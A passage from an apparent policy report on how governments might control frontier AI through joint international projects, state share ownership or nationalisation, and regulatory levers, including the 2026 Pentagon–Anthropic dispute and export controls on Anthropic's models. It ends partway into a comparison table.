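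Belfield models the partnership partly on the Joint Strike Fighter programme, which built the F-35 aircraft. Turkey helped pay for the F-35 and Turkish firms made parts for it, but the United States expelled Turkey from the programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system.

### How Intelsat shared out votes

A joint project can give one member most of the votes and still leave the others some power. Intelsat, founded in 1964 to own a global system of communications satellites, did this for its first nine years. The United States could have built the system alone, but according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War and to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a private monopoly that served only rich countries.

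The founding treaty, printed as the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave each member a quota that set its share of the costs, ownership and votes. Negotiators based the quotas on expected use, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. The United States had 61 per cent, so it would pay $122 million of the expected $200 million cost, while Japan, with 2 per cent, would pay $4 million.

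The United States could win ordinary votes alone, but the committee could not meet unless some of the country's partners were present. Fourteen kinds of important decision, such as budgets and large contracts, needed at least 12.5 votes beyond the largest member's, or 73.5 in total. If the committee had not approved a contract after 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5 additional votes, or 69.5 in total.

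Suppose the committee is voting on a contract to build a satellite:

| Members in favour | Votes | In the first 60 days (73.5 needed) | After 60 days (69.5 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 61.0 | Fails | Fails |
| US, Canada, Australia, Japan | 69.5 | Fails | Passes |
| US, Britain, France | 75.5 | Passes | Passes |
| Everyone except the US | 39.0 | Fails | Fails |

The European countries had 30.5 votes between them. If they all voted together, they could delay the contract for 60 days, but after that the United States needed only the votes of Canada, Australia and Japan. No group of countries could pass anything the United States opposed.

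The allies accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. A permanent agreement took effect in 1973, capping the American vote at 40 per cent and beginning to transfer management of the system away from COMSAT, the American company that had run it from the start. Intelsat's members privatised it in 2001, after competition had cut its prices and the Cold War had ended.

A rule like this would suit decisions that partners mainly want to be able to stop, such as publishing a dangerous model or using it in a war. Forethought proposes such a rule for AGI. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes, and major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members.

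But votes give members little control if the host country can seize the machines. Forethought would put half of the data centres outside the United States and give every founding member a switch that could shut them down. The project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that no country could decrypt them alone. This protection is probably weakest in everyday use, because the weights must be decrypted for the model to run, and whoever controls the building might be able to copy them then.

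It is also less clear that the United States would agree this time. AI has more military uses than communications satellites did, and private companies own the leading models. But American developers depend on chips from Taiwan and chip-making machines from the Netherlands, whereas the satellite programme needed no foreign technology. Forethought thinks this dependence makes a deal more attractive to the United States but could slow the negotiations, because the allies can hold out for more.

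### What Europe has built together

OpenEuroLLM, the European Union's clearest attempt at a joint language model, brings together 20 universities, companies and computing centres. ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM* gives the project's budget as €37.4 million, of which €20.65 million comes from the EU, according to STEP, the EU's platform for strategic technologies. In December 2025 the project received over 10 million GPU-hours on four shared supercomputers (OpenEuroLLM, 2025), more than the main Apertus run used.

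OpenEuroLLM has produced results slowly. In its *First year progress and next steps* (2026), published in March, the project planned to release an 8-billion-parameter model by the summer. Its leader, Jan Hajič, said that it still needed more computing power for its final models. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* describes the first official model, which came out in December, almost two years after the project began. The model has 9 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which implies less than a tenth of the computation used to train Apertus. In the project's own tests, it is broadly competitive with other fully open models of its size. But it only continues text, and the project has yet to release a version that can act as an assistant.

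The Swiss built a much larger model in about eight months, with three institutions and one supercomputer. The comparison is a little unfair, since OpenEuroLLM has also produced shared datasets and software that works across different supercomputers. Still, having twenty partners probably slowed the project. Tan and colleagues complain that such consortia end up with "20 separate research agendas" competing for the same funding.

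They also warn that foreign companies can buy what public money helped build. In 2024, the American chip maker AMD bought Silo AI, a Finnish company that had used publicly funded supercomputers, for $665 million. The company, now called AMD Silo AI, co-leads OpenEuroLLM.

Other European teams are also building models. The University of Edinburgh School of Informatics has announced EuroLLM-22B, which a separate group trained with help from the European supercomputing network. Slator reports that in July 2026 the European Commission's translation department released its own model for the EU's 24 official languages, based on the open model Mixtral. Some duplication is harmless while models are this cheap, but Europe couldn't afford to duplicate frontier models.

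Europe has had more success sharing computers. EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and participating states, buys supercomputers that its smaller members could not easily afford alone. Its German machine, JUPITER, was among the world's ten most powerful in November 2026, and a second machine of that class is due in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

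The EU's next plan is much larger. On 30 July 2026, the EU invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", data centres for training advanced AI (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories* puts public funding at more than €10 billion, including member states' contributions, and hoped-for private investment at another €20 billion. But only about €1 billion was committed when the call opened (Stan, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid*, 2026).

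Even the full €30 billion (about $35 billion) is less than the $38 billion that Epoch AI estimates a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs. Spreading the money over seven sites lets more countries host one but leaves each site well short of the largest American ones. Each could still be big enough to train a model a year or so behind the frontier. Even with the gigafactories, Europe would still have to decide who would train a joint model. The Commission announced a Frontier AI Initiative in October 2025 to bring Europe's leading developers together, but no joint European model was near the frontier by late 2026.

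### Slow decisions and national shares

International projects can take decades. The members of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, signed their agreement in 2006 and now expect research to begin in 2034. Tan and colleagues blame some of ITER's delays on changing political and financial commitments. An AI project that took this long would finish too late to be useful.

Intelsat was much faster. Its members signed the first agreement two years after Congress approved the plan, and the first satellite went up eight months later. The United States made this possible by negotiating with a small group, putting off the hardest questions and ordering the satellite before anyone signed. An AI project could copy all three steps by starting with a few countries and a laboratory that already trains good models.

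Governments also want their money back as contracts for their own companies. The European Space Agency has a rule, called geographical return, that each country receives contracts roughly in proportion to its contribution. ITER's members supply many of the reactor's parts. Dividing work like this can be expensive even in a successful project. When Airbus built the A380, its German and French engineers used incompatible versions of their design software, so the wiring didn't fit and deliveries slipped by about two years.

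Pretraining would be especially hard to divide. Belfield cites an experiment in which training a small model across separate locations took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long as usual, though results may differ for large models. The states would do better to pretrain in one place and give other members the work that splits easily, such as collecting data in their languages, testing the model, and running it for local users.

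Intelsat's treaty sensibly required its managers to choose the best bid and consider a company's nationality only when bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery time. Tan and colleagues similarly reject permanent national quotas, and they want a plan for shutting the joint company down if it fails. Governments would find both conditions hard to accept, since a minister who has spent $1 billion on a joint project will want jobs at home in return.

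### American chips and Chinese rivals

A project without the United States would still need American chips. Stan makes this point about the gigafactories, and it applies equally to a European institute or an Airbus-style consortium. The US government could refuse export licences or attach conditions to them. Buyers have more bargaining power as a group, particularly if the Netherlands joins, because it could withhold its chip-making machines. Belfield thinks allies could use this leverage to win a place in an American project, but doubts they would press it hard, because East Asian countries rely on the United States for protection against China.

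An allied partnership would secure the chips but could make rivalry with China worse. Belfield expects it to ease that rivalry, because a government can't easily plan a surprise attack when it has to persuade several allies first, and because the project could reassure China by sharing some test results and details of its training runs. This is plausible for the risk of a surprise attack, but China would also see a group of its rivals trying to reserve the best chips for themselves. Forethought would go further and shut countries out of AI trade if they refused to stop training frontier models. The Chinese government would probably take that as an attempt to keep it permanently behind, and spend more on its own models.

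Both proposals also depend on a large lead, which would give the members time to test their models properly. By December 2026 the lead looked small, since the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model.

Forethought offers China incentives to stop, including cheap access to the models, a share of the profits and a promise not to use AI against its sovereignty. It would also leave Taiwan out of the founding members to make China more likely to join, although the project would need Taiwanese chips. China would have to trust a promise from a project in which the United States held most of the votes. A consortium of middle-sized countries would alarm China less, but it could not slow down the United States or China.

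## Could a government take over an AI company, or take a stake in one?

A government that took over an AI company would get a finished frontier model, contracts for chips and the people who know how to build the next model, if they stayed. A new national or international project would need years to assemble all that. Only the United States could realistically take over OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, because all three are American. In 2026 a left-wing senator and President Trump both said that the American public should own part of such companies, though they differed widely on how much.

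### What each kind of ownership lets a state do

Shareholders elect a company's directors, the directors appoint a chief executive, and the chief executive's staff decide which models to train and on what data. A state's power as a shareholder therefore depends on the votes and special rights that come with its shares.

A small stake without votes gives a government a share of any dividends and access to the accounts that every shareholder sees, but little else. The US government's stake of roughly 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel, reported by GMA Network, is close to this, because the government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. A similar stake in Anthropic would let officials see the company's earnings but not the data used to train its models.

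A golden share lets its holder veto a fixed list of decisions. The US government got one in 2025, when Nippon Steel of Japan bought US Steel, and can use it to stop US Steel from closing certain plants or moving its headquarters abroad. In an AI company, the list might cover a sale to a foreign buyer, the publication of weights, or the withdrawal of a model that public services depend on. A golden share is cheap because the state doesn't have to buy the rest of the company. But a veto can't make a company build anything. It also covers only the decisions someone thought of in advance, and a list written in 2020 probably wouldn't have included the publication of weights.

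A government with half of a company's voting shares can block a merger or a change to the company's constitution. It can also choose the whole board if the other half is spread among thousands of investors and some of them don't vote. If 80 per cent of those investors' shares vote, for example, the government wins every contested election by 50 votes to 40. If a single founder owns the other half, the government and the founder can deadlock. Much smaller stakes can matter when ownership is scattered. A 15 per cent stake in the mining company MP Materials made the US Department of Defense its largest shareholder, according to CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*.

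Full nationalisation removes the other shareholders, so the state can appoint the managers and give them any lawful order. But a government that controls a company may choose not to direct it. After rescuing General Motors in 2009, the US government owned about 61 per cent of the company and left most business decisions to its managers.

| Decision | Small non-voting stake | Golden share | Half the votes | Full nationalisation |
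|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to train, and on which data | Observe what the company publishes | Observe what the company publishes | Force through the board, unless deadlocked | Force |
| Publishing the weights | Observe | Block, if listed | Block through the board, often force | Force or block |
| Selling the company abroad | Observe | Block, if listed | Block | Block |
| Prices and access | Observe | Block some changes, if listed | Often force | Force |
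| Withdrawing a model | Observe | Block, if listed | Often force or block | Force or block |

### The Sanders bill

Bernie Sanders, a senator from Vermont (not the data scientist Nathan Sanders, who writes with Schneier), chose half the votes. Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, argued that companies built AI from humanity's books, art and conversations, mostly without permission, so the wealth should benefit everyone. The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which he introduced on 18 June 2026, would work like this:

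1. The tax applies to any company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, AI chips and other computing equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Apertus would fall just below that last threshold, and Grok 4 is about 50 times above it.
2. Companies that also do other business must split off the AI part within 90 days.
3. Each AI company issues new shares until the Treasury holds half of every class. A company with 100 shares would issue 100 more, and its existing owners would go from owning all of it to owning half.
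4. Whenever the company issues more shares later, including to its staff, it gives the fund an equal number free.
5. A commission of seven, whom the president appoints from lists supplied by congressional leaders, votes the shares and picks as many directors as the votes allow.

The commission's directors could put worker welfare, public safety, fair competition and the environment ahead of profit, and shareholders couldn't sue them for it. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter. But its staff's maximum pay would be somewhat below the ordinary federal limit of $197,200, which is very little for overseeing some of the most valuable companies in the world.

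The American Action Forum, a free-market think tank, points out that the bill overrides company rules that normally require the board or shareholders to approve new shares. It also bypasses special voting rights. At Anthropic, a group of outside advisers called the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of the seven directors through shares that carry no right to profits, according to *Anthropic prepares to give CEO Amodei, other founders supervoting shares*. Because the Treasury would receive half of every class of shares, it would hold as many of these special shares as the trust, and the two could deadlock over most of the board.

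Sanders describes the result as "equal representation" on each board, but the bill's text would give the fund more power than that, because a fund with half the votes could often elect every director. A company that paid too little tax would also owe extra stock, apparently raising the state's share to 60 per cent.

The 90-day deadline is probably the least realistic part. AT&T took two years to carry out the break-up it agreed to in 1982, even though its local telephone companies were easy to tell apart from its long-distance business. Google's AI would probably be harder to separate, because Google runs AI models inside its search engine. The bill also bars any entity in another line of business from holding an AI company, which, read literally, would make Amazon and Google sell their shares in Anthropic.

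### Would everyone get $1,000?

Sen. Bernie Sanders' office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5 per cent annual dividend could pay every American more than $1,000. The arithmetic is correct, since 5 per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 each for some 343 million people.

Finding the $350 billion would be harder, because under the bill no payment may require the fund to sell shares. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* reports that the senator expects the money to come from dividends, though he acknowledges that many AI companies aren't profitable. Companies pay the same dividend on every share of a class, so they would have to pay out $700 billion in total for the fund to receive $350 billion. That is more than six times the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic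 in August 2026. The bill also covers profitable chipmakers, but even they don't usually pay out much. If the companies paid 1 per cent of their value a year in dividends, which would be generous for large technology companies, each American would get about $200.

The senator's office also says that if the companies lose value, they would bear the losses and the federal government would not. That is only partly true. The government would have paid nothing for its shares, so it would have no investment to lose, but its half of the companies would be worth less and the payments would shrink.

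Roll Call described the bill as unlikely to become law in a Republican Congress. If it hasn't passed when that Congress ends in January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

### Trump's interest and OpenAI's 5 per cent

On 5 June, President Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in AI companies and make the public their partner (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). The main difference from the Sanders bill is that Trump was discussing stakes that companies would hand over voluntarily (Axios, *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*, 2026). Five days after his remarks, technology executives had apparently not yet received invitations to the meeting he had promised (Mitchell, *Trump Reveals Controversial Plan to Make Americans 'Very Rich'*, 2026).

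OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been privately pitching a public stake for months. By early July, the proposal was for each leading American developer to put 5 per cent of its shares into a fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. OpenAI's part would be worth $42.6 billion, according to Tom's Hardware, based on the company's $852 billion valuation in its March funding round. The talks were at an early stage, a deal might have needed an act of Congress, and Google, Meta and Anthropic had not said they would join.

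The sum comes to a one-time total of only $124 per American. A 1 per cent dividend on OpenAI's contribution would pay each American $1.24 a year. Like India's possible stake in Sarvam, a 5 per cent stake would be too small to change what OpenAI builds.

The talks seem to have produced no deal, since there was no public sign of one by early December 2026. Anthropic is meanwhile putting 5 per cent of its shares into a philanthropic Public Benefit Fund, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Charities may gain a great deal from the fund, but it gives voters no control over the company.

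### Nationalising the companies if they fail

In August, Schneier and Sanders proposed that the US government fully nationalise OpenAI and Anthropic, rather than let them collapse, if investors decided the companies couldn't earn a growing return. The government would split each company in two. The part that invents models would become something like a national laboratory under congressional oversight, and the part that runs them would become a regulated utility with local or regional owners. The new bodies would take no advertising, use properly licensed data and stop competing through duplicate training runs.

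They gave three reasons to expect failure: a frontier model loses its value within months, the best models perform similarly, and open-weight models not far behind them are free.

Three months later, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. It raised $81 billion at $83 a share, more than any company had raised in a first sale, and the shares closed at $97.17 that day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Fortune has since reported that they fell below $83 within a week but were about 45 per cent above it by 4 December. So the condition doesn't hold for Anthropic. OpenAI is harder to judge because it hasn't listed its shares, and it projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, as Lichtenberg notes. One successful sale doesn't guarantee that either company will survive a crash.

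A more basic problem with the proposal is that if the companies failed because anyone could download a nearly equal model, the government could download it too, and would have less reason to spend $23–28 billion a year keeping two laboratories at the frontier. Nationalisation makes more sense in a crash where investors everywhere stop funding new models and the free ones stop improving too. Taking over OpenAI and Anthropic and keeping their staff might then be the quickest way for a state to continue developing models.

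### The price of a majority

If the government wanted Anthropic while it was thriving, it would have to buy the shares, and the price would depend on which valuation it used. The company is valued at $1.3 trillion in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) and at $1.75 trillion in The Straits Times, although both use the same closing price of $97.17. At that price, the lower valuation implies 13.4 billion shares and the higher one 18 billion, so the lower figure probably leaves out options and other shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued.

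| Valuation of Anthropic | Cost of half | Years of the whole federal research budget |
|---|---|---|
| $1.3 trillion (first-day close, lower share count) | $650 billion | 3.3 |
| $1.5 trillion (offer price) | $750 billion | 3.8 |
| $1.75 trillion (first-day close, higher share count) | $875 billion | 4.4 |

The last column uses Schneier and Sanders's figure of $200 billion a year for federal research and development. Buyers usually have to offer more than the market price to win control, and a 30 per cent premium would raise the highest figure to about $1.14 trillion. Buying half of OpenAI at its March valuation would cost another $426 billion.

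For $875 billion, the government could instead fund its own frontier programme for more than 30 years at 2026 costs, though costs are rising so fast that the money would run out much sooner. This comparison slightly understates the case for buying shares, because the government could later sell them. It sold its stake in General Motors at a loss of roughly $11 billion on the $49.5 billion it had put in.

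Buying a majority of the ordinary shares might not give a government control of Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's special shares aren't on the market, and before the sale Anthropic was preparing to give its founders shares with extra votes. A government could spend $875 billion and get half the profits but only a minority of board seats. To be sure of control, it would need either the consent of the founders and the trust or a law that overrode them.

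### What American law allows

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets the government take private property for public use only if it pays "just compensation", which courts usually set at market value. Nationalising all of Anthropic at its first-day price would therefore cost up to $1.75 trillion.

Whether the Sanders bill takes property in this sense is open to dispute. *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026) argues against the bill and cites the authors' Cato Institute colleague Ilya Somin, who considers seizing half a company's stock an obvious confiscation, whatever Congress calls it. The Supreme Court's decision in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) gives this view some support. A government scheme had made raisin growers hand over part of their crop, 47 per cent in one year, and the court held that the government had to pay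 for the raisins. On the other side, the court has long said that ordinary taxes are not takings, and under the bill shareholders would keep all their shares, although companies would issue new ones that halved the value of each existing share.

The raisin growers also lost no land, so that last distinction may not persuade a judge. If the courts required compensation at market value, the government would owe about $7 trillion, which is the fund's full value and roughly what the government spends in a year. The Constitution also requires Congress to divide a direct tax on property among the states by population, which is presumably why the bill calls its charge an excise on AI activity.

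Nationalising an AI company would be much cheaper after it failed, which is an advantage of Schneier and Sanders's timing. When Britain nationalised the bank Northern Rock in 2008, an independent valuer decided that the shares were worth nothing without government support, so shareholders got nothing. In the US, shareholders of a bankrupt AI company would probably get little more, although its lenders would have claims on the chips and perhaps the model weights.

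The Defense Production Act, a law of 1950, gives the president a good deal of power over companies but no general right to own them. Under it the president can:

- make a company accept defence contracts and fill them ahead of other orders
- direct scarce materials to particular uses
- demand information about an industry's capacity
- use loans, purchases and equipment to expand production

A president could probably use the Defense Production Act to make a cloud company reserve chips for a defence project. Making Anthropic retrain a model on different principles would be much harder to justify under the act, which is mainly about supplying goods and services. The original version let presidents requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had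 not authorised it. An older military-service law still allows the government to take over a plant that refuses certain defence orders, with compensation, but it is doubtful whether that would cover model weights.

Voluntary stakes raise fewer constitutional problems but still need a legal basis. Huddleston and DeHaven say the Trump administration has taken stakes in more than 20 companies without clear government-wide authority. In February 2025, Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund, but DeHaven, quoted in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, says an executive order can't create one.

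### Would the staff stay?

A government that took over an AI company against its employees' wishes could acquire the weights and chips, but the employees would be free to resign, and it could end up with a model that none of the remaining staff knew how to improve. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, they had full legal authority, but more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within five days.

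Schneier and Sanders want to pay staff in line with the civil service, and accept that some would leave if other private laboratories could still afford them. There would be fewer offers after a crash, but Google could still pay researchers out of its advertising profits. The ordinary maximum for federal pay is about 85 per cent below Anthropic's average cost per employee. The proposal is modelled on the national laboratories, but most of those avoid civil service pay by hiring through contractors, and a nationalised OpenAI would probably have to do the same.

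The Sanders bill would keep the companies private, but it would make paying people in shares more expensive. For every share a company gave an engineer, it would give another to the fund, so existing owners would give up twice as much to make the same offer. The same rule would apply when a company sold shares to pay for chips.

### When the owner is also the regulator

Axios calculates that a 2 per cent stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion to the government, which would then have a financial reason to help that company grow. OpenAI made its offer while the White House was still deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Even if neither side linked the two subjects, it was awkward for OpenAI to offer shares to the people who controlled its next product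 launch.

Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told The Financial Express that owning shares makes a government "more focused on ensuring that its investment pays off". The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* argues that a government that regulates a company, buys from it and owns shares in it comes to share in its decisions as well as its profits. Huddleston and DeHaven worry that procurement offices would favour companies the government partly owns.

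The government already takes 21 per cent of these companies' profits in corporation tax, which works rather like a large non-voting stake, and few people think that makes safety rules impossible. But the tax applies equally to start-ups and giants, while a stake pays only if the chosen company succeeds. Huddleston and DeHaven recall that Yahoo seemed to have won the search market in the late 1990s, and ask what would have happened if the government had invested in it.

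That objection applies to OpenAI's plan and to a takeover of two particular companies. It is weaker against the Sanders bill, because the fund would own half of every large AI company and so have little reason to favor one over another. It would still have reason to protect them all from newcomers. The same commission would also appoint directors at companies that are supposed to compete. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate them, but it could hardly avoid learning all their plans.

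The dividend may create a bigger conflict than the shares do. The commission is separate from the agencies that write safety rules, and its directors are allowed to put safety before profit. But the dividend could give voters a financial reason to oppose those rules. If each American received $1,020 a year, a safety rule that cut the value of AI companies by 10 per cent would cost a family of four about $400 a year, and voters would complain to politicians.

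Huddleston and DeHaven of Cato also fear that a state with a large stake could limit what chatbots say about the government, or look at what users ask them. The senator answers that a few billionaires now hold that power "with virtually no democratic input". He is right about who holds it, but the bill doesn't limit how the commission's directors could use it. It has no rule against making a model more flattering to the president or giving the commission access to users' conversations. Congress could add both rules in a page or two.

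## Could a government steer private models without owning them?

In June 2026, a letter from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its most advanced models for every customer, although the government owned no shares in the company. This was a case of soft nationalisation, in which the state gains more control over a private company while the owners keep their shares. Governments have six main ways to gain this control, and each affects different decisions about a model.

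### Six levers

Reporting requirements give officials information about private models but no direct say over them. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of powerful models to share safety-test results and details of large computing clusters, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office. A government that knows about a training run in advance can at least prepare for the model, or use another means of control in time.

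Pre-release testing lets officials examine a model before the public gets it. If they can also block the release, they decide when the model comes out and what safeguards it needs. If testing is voluntary, they can only advise, and a developer that expects a bad result may decline to take part.

A government can use purchasing terms to decide what its own copy of a model may do, and sometimes what values it should express. These terms don't apply to the models the company sells to other customers, though a very large customer can influence those too.

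A government can also control who gets access to a model by requiring export licences or by approving a developer's list of customers. Officials can do this without understanding how the model works, so it is probably the quickest form of control.

Security clearance rules determine which companies and employees can work on secret versions of a model. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the Pentagon cleared it to support classified projects. These rules would keep out many foreign researchers, as they would at a public laboratory.

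A government can influence which developers are able to attempt the largest training runs by giving some priority over others for chips, electricity, land or permits. This affects a developer's next model more than its current one.

None of these levers can easily make a company build something it would lose money on, unless the government pays for it.

The Cairo Review predicts that the United States will escalate in stages, from reporting and testing to conditions on release, and then to classified development and priority access to hardware. Events in 2026 were less orderly, with the first big fight, over military use, coming before the government had a settled way of testing new models.

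### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy ruled out two military uses of its model Claude: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company had no technical means of enforcing these limits, because it can't see what the Pentagon does with Claude. The dispute then went as follows:

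1. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.
2. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.
3. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions.
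4. Anthropic refused on 26 February.
5. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company.
6. On 3 March Hegseth signed the formal label.

Hegseth's two threats contradict each other, since one treats Claude as a danger to the military and the other as essential to it.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The law in that case covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage a military system, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would or could do this. The company can't change or shut down a model after delivering it. The day after Hegseth signed the label, Emil Michael, the official who had written the case for it, emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very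 close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public.

The second law, from 2018, is broader. A company has 60 days to challenge an exclusion under it, and can do so only in the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). That court upheld the label by two votes to one on 25 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but read the law as covering anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it stops doing what the military needs, whatever the motive. It also thought the lack of a remote off switch made little difference, because the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude and Anthropic trains each one.

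Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had been concerned with deception, and Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

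The Pentagon has a good argument that elected governments, rather than their suppliers, should decide how an army uses a lawful tool. But it could have acted on that argument by buying from someone else, which Lin said it was free to do. The label went much further. The agreement was worth at most $100 million a year to Anthropic, while the company estimated that the bans together would cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. Most of the government's bargaining power therefore came from the threat to Anthropic's business with other customers.

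### A voluntary order, then a compulsory letter

President Trump had planned to sign an executive order on advanced AI on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). He signed a scaled-back version on 2 June. The text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets up this process:

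1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of cyber abilities to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
3. Officials and developers choose those partners together.

All of this is voluntary. The order rules out any licensing requirement for new models and gives nobody rights they could enforce in court. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the process could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short.

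Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national, including the company's foreign employees, from using Mythos 5 or Fable 5, the generally available version of Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching off both models for everyone.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials described a way around Fable 5's safeguards only verbally. Anthropic thought this method had exposed only a few minor software flaws that other models could also find. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government published no evidence, so outsiders couldn't tell who was right.

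The government didn't publish the order or its legal basis, as Just Security notes. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter and cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Such letters take effect at once, without the public consultation a new rule would need, according to Lawfare. It is doubtful that export law reaches this far, according to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, because the letter restricted the models themselves without identifying any controlled information in their answers.

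The 2018 act exempts the department's decisions from the usual law on court review of agencies, so Anthropic had little prospect of a quick appeal and negotiated instead. The department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 came back the next day with extra filters that passed some cybersecurity questions to a weaker model, a change to a commercial product that officials had obtained without a public rule or a hearing.

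On 24 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, Sam Altman told OpenAI staff that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners and would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026). The request came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cyber security and one for science and technology. OpenAI could in theory have refused, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

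By mid-July the administration was also deciding who could use the two companies' restricted cybersecurity models, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). In April Anthropic had chosen those users itself. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but people who spoke to CNBC disagreed.

### An unpublished framework and an accord

Under the June order, agencies had until 1 August to design the testing framework. The administration still hadn't published it by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) described it as a licensing system in all but name. Outsiders didn't know which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether companies that took part could still share their models with other governments. The last question matters to Britain,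 whose AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

On 29 September six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

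The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed them with the government's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company has promised:

| What the company will do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | End of December 2026 |
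| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Bring in minimum company standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Have independent directors meet to check compliance (an aim, not a firm promise) | End of January 2027 |

The promises are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. The accord is better than nothing, but an auditor whom a company hires and can dismiss is much weaker than a public examiner with legal powers. The task force is also awkwardly placed to judge at least one company, Anthropic, because Emil Michael, one of the task force's vice chairs, wrote in a March memo that the company was hostile and an unacceptable threat to national security.

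The six interventions compare like this:

| Intervention | Who decided | Authority | Could the company appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
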